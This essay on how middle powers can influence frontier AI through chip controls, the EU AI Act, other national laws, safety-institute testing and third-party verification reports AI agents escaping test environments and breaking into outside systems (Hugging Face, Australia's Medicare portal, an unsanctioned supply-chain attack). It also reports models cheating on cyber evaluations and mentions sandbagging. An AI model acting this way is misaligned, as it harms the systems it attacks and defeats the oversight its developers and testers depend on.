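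A regulatory haven needs chips, and a large cluster takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Havens become a much smaller problem if chip suppliers agree not to sell to them.

### Belfield's bargain of chips for safeguards

Belfield turns this idea into a proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. A new international AI agency would set standards for frontier development and check whether each state met them. Only states that met them could import large quantities of advanced chips, but the others could regain access by complying.

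The suppliers would enforce the agreement in stages. A registry would record each advanced chip from factory to data centre, beginning with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then check whether samples of chips were at their recorded locations. Later chips could allow remote location checks, because the time a chip takes to respond to a signal limits how far away it can be. The threat of losing access to new chips should remain effective because chips are hard to stockpile. A host that lost access would keep its existing machines but fall steadily further behind.

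Hosts seem willing to change policy in exchange for chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, and Egan reports that the deal would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chatham House thinks the UAE bargained well, using its money and energy supplies to become a valued partner, but warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

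Malaysia is even less able to refuse. Data centres have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A country in this position will accept most conditions if every supplier insists on them, but it has a strong reason not to impose them first, because its neighbours might not follow.

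So the bargain depends mainly on the suppliers, and their side of it looks weakest. The United States would have to turn away paying customers for the sake of safety. It came closest to setting such conditions worldwide in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to cap chip exports to most countries. Industry and allies protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Egan, who wants the US government to promote exports, fears that tight restrictions will encourage hosts to look for other suppliers, and China is investing heavily in becoming one.

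When Belfield wrote in September 2024, US federal rules on reporting large training runs seemed to be developing. The current federal arrangement with the labs is voluntary, so the United States would be demanding that the UAE adopt duties it doesn't impose on a data centre in Texas. Belfield thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access, and expects critics to call the scheme unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty. Both complaints would be much harder to answer if the United States, the main supplier, were exempt in practice.

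### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to close the Johor route with a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers chips that stay in a third country while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but its May 2026 guidance had let bona fide data-centre operators continue existing work.

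Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, under the same US controls on foreign-made goods that constrain ASML. An operator that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and operators already serving them have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt.

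Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier example perform 16-bit operations, each scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold. The rule therefore restricts Chinese customers at a scale far below frontier training.

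A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS gives weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for the controls, but whether a company needs a licence depends mostly on where it has its headquarters. The rule doesn't require an American lab in Johor to test its models.

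Host governments had little visible part in this. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on the day of publication, and comments were open for 60 days afterwards. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply. His government was still asking Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Six days later the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related entities, including Speedmatrix, and Malaysia passed the instruction on to its data centres. One former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never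 be built.

The United States still needs host countries to help enforce the rule. American officials can't search a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that "tolerate evasion", threats it wouldn't need if it could enforce the rule alone. Operators in these countries now have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power each customer uses across linked sites. A host that wanted reports of large training runs could build on those records at fairly low cost, but it would have to apply the reporting requirement to American tenants too, and they could build their next cluster in another country.

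## Laws that set conditions for selling AI

A government can set the terms on which companies sell a model even if it has no say over where they train it. A lab can move its data centres to avoid rules it dislikes, but it must still follow European rules to sell to customers in Europe. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach in its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies, including foreign ones, that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

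### How a sales rule changes development elsewhere

A lab can respond to an unwelcome condition by leaving the market, selling a separate version there, or changing its product everywhere. Scholars call the last response the Brussels effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to run systems with weaker protections for people outside the EU.

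Researchers disagree about whether AI rules will spread in the same way. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is easier to divide by market, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full risk assessments to European customers and disclose only the minimum elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules for them may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) expects the EU's safety measures to become the global baseline for companies that accept them, because the measures apply to the model rather than to particular products built on it.

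Iradukunda's argument seems strongest for testing and security. A lab needs to test only once whether a model can help with biological weapons, and it can't limit the model's protection against theft to Europe. The argument is weaker for safeguards that run alongside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions, because a company could switch these off for users in other countries.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

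The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and such models fall under the Act's strictest duties. The Commission can also designate other models as carrying systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in about three days, so the law can cover models well behind the frontier.

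Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They may do this testing themselves, without an outside evaluator. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address.

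Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and use as evidence that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, whereas the Act only requires them "without undue delay".

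The Code contains the most detailed safety rules in any of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. However, they explain that following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only official technical standards can do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the Act also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU, so the Code binds only the companies that signed it.

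The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only a year later, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

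### Enforcement since August 2026

The first cases were accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

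OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the company did not report an episode in May, when its agents targeted a software registry called RubyGems. Independent security researchers made the episode public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that attempt. The Act does not clearly state how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

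By September the Commission had sent AI developers its first formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

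On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December neither had opened, and a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was "currently assessing" the replies.

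The investigations may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that it is a product law built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission says a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

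The Commission's interpretation would make the law much more useful, because the most dangerous period for a new model may come before its release. But a recall would not affect copies inside the lab, and the law gives regulators little power over a model that a company keeps entirely for its own use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools but notes that a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problem.

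### What other middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues compared the EU with nineteen countries, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and the United Kingdom. They chose the sample based on regional spread and the languages they could read. To check that it covered a wide range, they scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defence, resources, diplomacy, institutions and participation in international AI governance. France scored highest, at 8.15, and Kenya lowest, at 3.42. The sample isn't random, so its percentages don't describe governments in general.

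The researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and found 101 documents that define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks. They coded each relevant provision under four headings: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting violations; and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

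Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have something under at least three headings, but only the EU and South Korea have written binding, economy-wide duties for companies that build general-purpose models. France and Germany have such duties through EU law. The study's summary lists only the EU as having a binding evaluation duty for developers, but its detailed findings also include Article 30 of South Korea's law. Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

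| Main approach to evaluation | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | EU, South Korea | Little enforcement so far |
| Testing by the government, or conditions on its purchases | United Kingdom, Canada, Japan | Developers take part by agreement, or only if they sell to the government |
| Published testing methods | Singapore, India | Companies can ignore them |
| Existing regulators and public buyers | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Duties fall mainly on those who use AI |
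| Draft laws | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | None had passed by July 2026 |

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 involve companies or agencies assessing themselves. South Africa had no provisions under any heading after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

The researchers acknowledge that the EU's strong results partly reflect the study's design, because they took many of their categories from the AI Act. They also coded what documents require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance as an instruction.

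### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A government decree sets the threshold for its safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Companies whose systems exceed the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have done so. Large foreign companies with no Korean office must appoint a local representative whom officials can contact.

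The Act's duties apply to "AI business operators", which include both model developers and companies that build products with models. This avoids some arguments about who is responsible. However, the Act is less specific than the EU's law about the worst dangers. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not to biological weapons or loss of control.

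They also found no channel for reporting serious AI incidents in either the Act or the decree. Voluntary guidelines do ask financial companies to tell their supervisor about AI incidents that could spread through the financial system. In July the government was consulting on a further notice for companies above the compute threshold, which may fill part of the gap.

As passed, South Korea's Act caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a tiny amount for a frontier lab, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A lab that complies probably wants to stay on good terms with the Korean government and its customers. The law is therefore a test of whether foreign developers will follow a clear rule when the fine for breaking it is negligible.

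### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had no comparable law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, and OpenAI did not reveal the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

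Schwab and colleagues' mapping helps to explain the delay. Before the breach, Australia had addressed incident reporting by AI developers only in non-binding guidance. The government was also slow in its own handling of the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry in Canberra, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) found that the breach had exposed gaps in the country's cyber defences.

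The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) lists several options ministers had after the harm had occurred: a possible law enforcement response, new AI laws from 2027, mandatory reporting of breaches and closer scrutiny of data centres. A prosecution might be difficult, because computer crime laws usually require intent and OpenAI may not have intended its agent to enter the portal. But Australia doesn't need to settle whether the model was on sale, because the agent entered an Australian government system.

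In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for controlling agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Anthropic also appeared before the committee. By November, the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

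Within a few weeks of the disclosure, Australia had obtained an apology, a public explanation and some promises. It is hard to tell how much Australia changed OpenAI's conduct, because the company had announced a framework for faster incident reporting about a week before the Medicare breach made headlines. At that time it was already under scrutiny from the Commission, the press and its own current and former staff.

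### Does this leverage fade?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that politics makes European enforcement against the labs very fragile. He accepts that setting conditions for entry to an important market in practice regulates development, because companies can't build a separate frontier model for each market. He also considers the Code's safety chapter a very effective way of implementing the Act.

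Leicht argues that the GDPR succeeded because officials negotiated it while few politicians were paying attention, and because companies had built their systems around it before strong opposition formed. AI is now too prominent to be regulated that way. European voters may not want to leave it to EU officials, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that constrain American companies. If a European requirement became a real burden, a lab could ask the US government for help, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would behave very differently. He also thinks the Act adds little to the transparency that California's law already requires.

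Some of what happened in 2026 supports his view. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation of either lab over the breaches, and outside researchers, not the AI Office, uncovered the RubyGems episode. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and American AI companies.

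So far, however, a small staff and unclear wording appear to be bigger causes than American pressure. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and both labs replied to its requests. Public attention has also helped regulators in a way Leicht doesn't anticipate. The incidents of 2026 drew attention to AI's dangers, and within months Australia moved from guidance towards penalties. Leicht also seems to undervalue what the EU adds to California's transparency rules, since the AI Office can test a model itself and take it off the market.

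None of this settles the question, because Leicht's prediction is about rules that become burdensome, and answering a request for information takes a lab very little effort. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's July explanation of how its safety work matches the Code. That explanation is not strong evidence of influence either, because a company can publish such a document without changing anything it does. A billion-dollar fine, or an order that delayed a major release, would be a much better test. The Commission would have to decide whether to impose one knowing that the United States had cut off foreign access to two models in June with almost no warning.

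### What a small market can do alone

The EU can at least threaten to exclude a lab from a very large market. For example, suppose a lab sells $50 billion worth of AI services a year, with 15% of sales in the EU and 1% in a smaller country. Each considers a safety rule that would delay the lab's models everywhere and cost it $1 billion a year. The lab might well accept the EU's rule to keep $7.5 billion in sales, but it would probably leave the smaller country, where it sells only $500 million. If the rule required just $5 million of extra testing and paperwork, the lab would have good reason to comply in both places.

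Fines have the same problem. A fine of 3% of worldwide sales, or $1.5 billion, equals about ten weeks of the lab's sales in the EU but three years of its sales in the smaller country. If a small state copied the EU's formula, the lab could avoid future fines by leaving, and the state's hospitals and businesses would then lose access to the lab's models.

A small country can expect more from rules that take labs little effort to follow. It could ask for copies of the risk assessments and incident reports that labs already prepare for the AI Office. It could also require a developer to notify the government within days of learning that one of its agents has entered a public system. This would take a lab almost no work, and it might have spared Australia much of its wait, depending on when OpenAI first noticed the breach.

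## Testing models, verifying promises and mediating

Most of what regulators know about a frontier model comes from tests that its developer ran. AI safety institutes give governments a second opinion. Britain founded the best known of them, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. States without frontier labs can offer useful testing to the states that have them. This work might also qualify some states without labs to check promises that the United States and China make to each other.

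### How an institute tests a model

Testers first need access. A public model usually refuses dangerous requests, so an outsider can't tell whether it could carry them out. Testers need a version with the safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do, and for most frontier models only the developer can provide one. They also need the finished product, and enough time to attack it before release, to judge how well the safeguards work.

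They then choose tasks. Questions with known answers are easy to mark but a poor guide to what a model can do alone over several hours. Institutes therefore also give models tools and a goal in a simulated environment and let them work as agents. The result depends partly on how much computing power the model may use, and a cap that stops the test too early can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2026 AISI found that raising the usual caps changed both models' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

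Testers repeat each task because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. They also read the logs, not just the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may reach the goal without using the skill being tested, so its score is weak evidence of that skill.

The institute then reports what it found, and it makes sense to tell the developer first, since the company may be able to fix a fault before release. Other government agencies may need more detail than the public gets, because publishing a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers.

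Testing can also do harm. The nineteen events that AISI disclosed in July happened during its own cyber testing. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on targets through software they rely on). AISI has since tightened the security of its test systems but acknowledges that work remains.

### Why access is the weak point

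Developers take part in British testing by agreement. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Any of these companies could withhold its next model or provide it too late for a thorough test.

The lab's own government can also cut off access, as the US government did to British testers during the suspension of June 2026. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger legal position than AISI and can demand models, but it has few staff to examine them.

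Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. Many of the best are Chinese. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost access to American labs could therefore still study models not far behind the frontier. However, AISI warned that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability. Testing usually starts after an open-weight model is released, when the developer can no longer take it back.

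Access may be improving. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* noted in September 2026 that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. How useful this is will depend on which version of a model the evaluators get, how long they have it, and whether they can publish their findings without the lab's approval.

### The British tests of December 2026

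AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company, and its designers built in a route for attackers to find. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten.

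AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This time the designers planted no route. The aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit one by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

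AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that the model can usually solve this range. They don't prove that it always will, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still manage twelve in a row about once in twenty tries.

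Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI was struck by this approach, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

The results don't show that either model could enter a well-guarded company from outside or stay hidden once inside. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders, and it had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, much like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI will test the models with and without this extra access in the next version. It considers the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, since they can probably do more than the range required.

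The tests gave the British government an independent check on OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second condition. Without such tests, ministers would have had to guess whether OpenAI was overstating or understating its models' capabilities.

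Officials also learned how quickly the danger was growing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by mid-November AISI had seen a newer model succeed on every attempt for the price of a hotel room. The NCSC turned this into public advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warned that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

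But the tests gave Britain no control over the release. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, and the public saw AISI's results two weeks later. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help, but it is unclear whether the British findings influenced that decision.

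At the median prices, all 23 completed Astra runs would have cost about $7,000 in model use, which almost any government could afford. Expert work on the range is harder to come by, as is a relationship with OpenAI close enough to get an unreleased model without its safeguards. A smaller country might be able to borrow Britain's range, but it would still need OpenAI to supply the model.

### The network of institutes

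The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Kenya is the only African member, though there is a proposal for an African institute.

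Most of these bodies are small. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts their average budget at $10 million and their typical staff at a few dozen. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million, well above that average, to the taskforce that became AISI.

The network has run several joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried a shared method on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The next exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models and looked for five kinds of harm, such as help with violent crime and breaches of privacy. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Automated marking, in which one AI model grades another's answers, was less reliable in some languages than in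 others. A government that relied only on tests in English could easily miss weaknesses that affect its own citizens.

A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so their results are weak evidence about which models are safe.

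In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. Some members also work in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October, with 30 people (Akinai 2026, *Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes hold first joint technical meeting*, in Japanese).

None of this binds a lab, but it lets an institute in Nairobi or Canberra repeat a test designed in London and compare the results. If governments ever make a model's release depend on passing certain tests, the members will already have some experience of agreeing on what a fair test is.

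### Harms already present in poorer countries

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes are looking in the wrong place. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The authors found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-east Asia.

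One of their own audits shows what such checks can find. A Latin American government used a system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The auditors found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. They delivered their report in March 2020, and it has never been made public. The system involved no frontier model, so even a perfect test of one such as GPT-6.2 Astra would not have helped these children.

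Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with the Eticas Foundation, which carries out this kind of audit, so they have an interest in more funding for it. They also overstate their case when they claim that the institutes have no tools for present harms. AISI has studied AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fraud, and whether chatbots misinform voters. The languages exercise also tested safeguards for people whom English-language tests don't cover.

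The paper's main point still seems right. Wealthy countries have regulators, courts and private auditors to examine ordinary AI systems, while many poorer countries have almost none of these. Asking frontier testers to take on welfare algorithms would probably make them worse at both jobs, since the skills are quite different. It would be more practical, as the paper proposes, for the development banks and foundations that pay for such systems to make independent audits a condition of funding. This would also give poorer countries' governments a better reason to take an interest in frontier safety, because it would no longer look like an alternative to protecting their own citizens.

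### The shared science

Governments also need a common account of what the risks are. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers can reduce the danger. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. AISI coordinated the interim version, which came out in May 2024, and nearly a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China as well as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

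The report is a separate project from the network, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe it as the network's first publication. It summarises evidence without recommending particular policies, but their complaint that it sets no research agenda for evaluating AI in poorer countries still shows how much depends on who chooses the questions. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel of its own.

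The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out the research still needed on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore of more than a hundred people from eleven countries, including researchers from leading American labs and from Chinese universities. It argues that competitors can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

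The list of research topics was probably easier to agree on because it commits nobody to anything. Singapore provided a place where American and Chinese researchers could write it together. Neither the United States nor China could have hosted the same meeting without raising suspicions about its motives.

### Why rivals might accept a third country

If the United States and China agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI work, each would want proof that the other was complying. But if they inspected each other's labs, their inspectors could learn how to copy the other side's methods or attack its systems. An inspector from a third country would have less use for these secrets, and each side may find it easier to accept a finding of fault from that inspector than from its rival.

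Algeria played a similar part in the Iran hostage crisis. Under the agreement of January 1981, the United States placed Iranian assets in an escrow account, and the money could move only after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, so neither side had to trust the other to act first. Algeria also carried proposals between the two governments, which would not negotiate face to face. However, counting people on an aircraft is much easier than checking whether a lab has stopped a certain kind of training.

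In a closer technical parallel, Britain and Norway began studying in 2007 whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning its design. Their answer included an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it.

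An AI test could work much the same way. A lab would load its model onto sealed computers, inspectors would run tests agreed in advance, and only the result would leave the room. The inspectors could also record a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. Checking the fingerprint later would show whether the lab was using the model it had submitted. It would not reveal a second model the lab had kept secret, so inspectors would also need a way to monitor chips, as Belfield proposes.

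### South Korea, Singapore and India as brokers

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues more broadly that capable middle powers gain influence because AI models are hard to understand. Even full access to a model's inner workings may not show why it produces a particular answer. Regulators therefore check procedures and results, much as they approve a medicine on trial evidence before anyone fully understands how it works. Authority shifts towards whoever runs trusted audits and certification schemes. AISI's work supports this part of the argument, since its testers didn't need to understand GPT-6.2 Astra's inner workings to show that it could break into a network.

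Tran compares three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, so choosing either side outright would do it great harm. After the US imposed controls in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. The waivers gave it time, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule as a gain.

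Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on particular tasks without joining a bloc. Its main instrument is a voluntary governance framework, first issued in 2019, which connects the OECD's principles, international technical standards and South-east Asian data rules. Tran thinks partners rely on Singapore's procedures because they can't inspect the models themselves.

India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations. This increased India's influence, but it may not help a catastrophic-risk agreement, which needs governments to keep precaution on the agenda.

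Tran calls the study an initial exploration. It covers only three countries, leaving out Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and contains little on the EU, companies or standards bodies. Tran also does not claim that the three governments chose these strategies deliberately, or that a central position in trade and diplomatic networks leads directly to leverage. I think a larger gap is that none of the three countries inspected a frontier lab or certified a model on behalf of a rival power.

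### What a credible verifier needs

A verifier needs enough technical skill to catch a lab or a model that is hiding something. Models can deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that tested ten ways to detect it. Few governments employ people who can do this work.

Both sides must also trust the verifier with secrets. Some tests draw on classified knowledge, such as which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and inspectors may see trade secrets worth billions of dollars. AISI can get help from the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. But the US government takes a British security clearance seriously largely because the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together, and this gives the Chinese government a reason to distrust the clearance.

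Independence depends on what a state could lose by reporting an unwelcome result. A government that relies on one of the rivals for chips, models or military protection will find it hard to accuse that rival of cheating. On public evidence, the main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| State | Testing skill | Handling of secrets | Independence from both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The strongest outside the United States and China | Long experience, mostly with the United States | Weak, as a close US ally |
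| Japan, South Korea | Established institutes | Experience as US allies | Weak, because both rely on US protection |
| Singapore | A capable institute that has led joint tests | No known arrangement for inspecting labs | Fairly strong, though it needs American chips |
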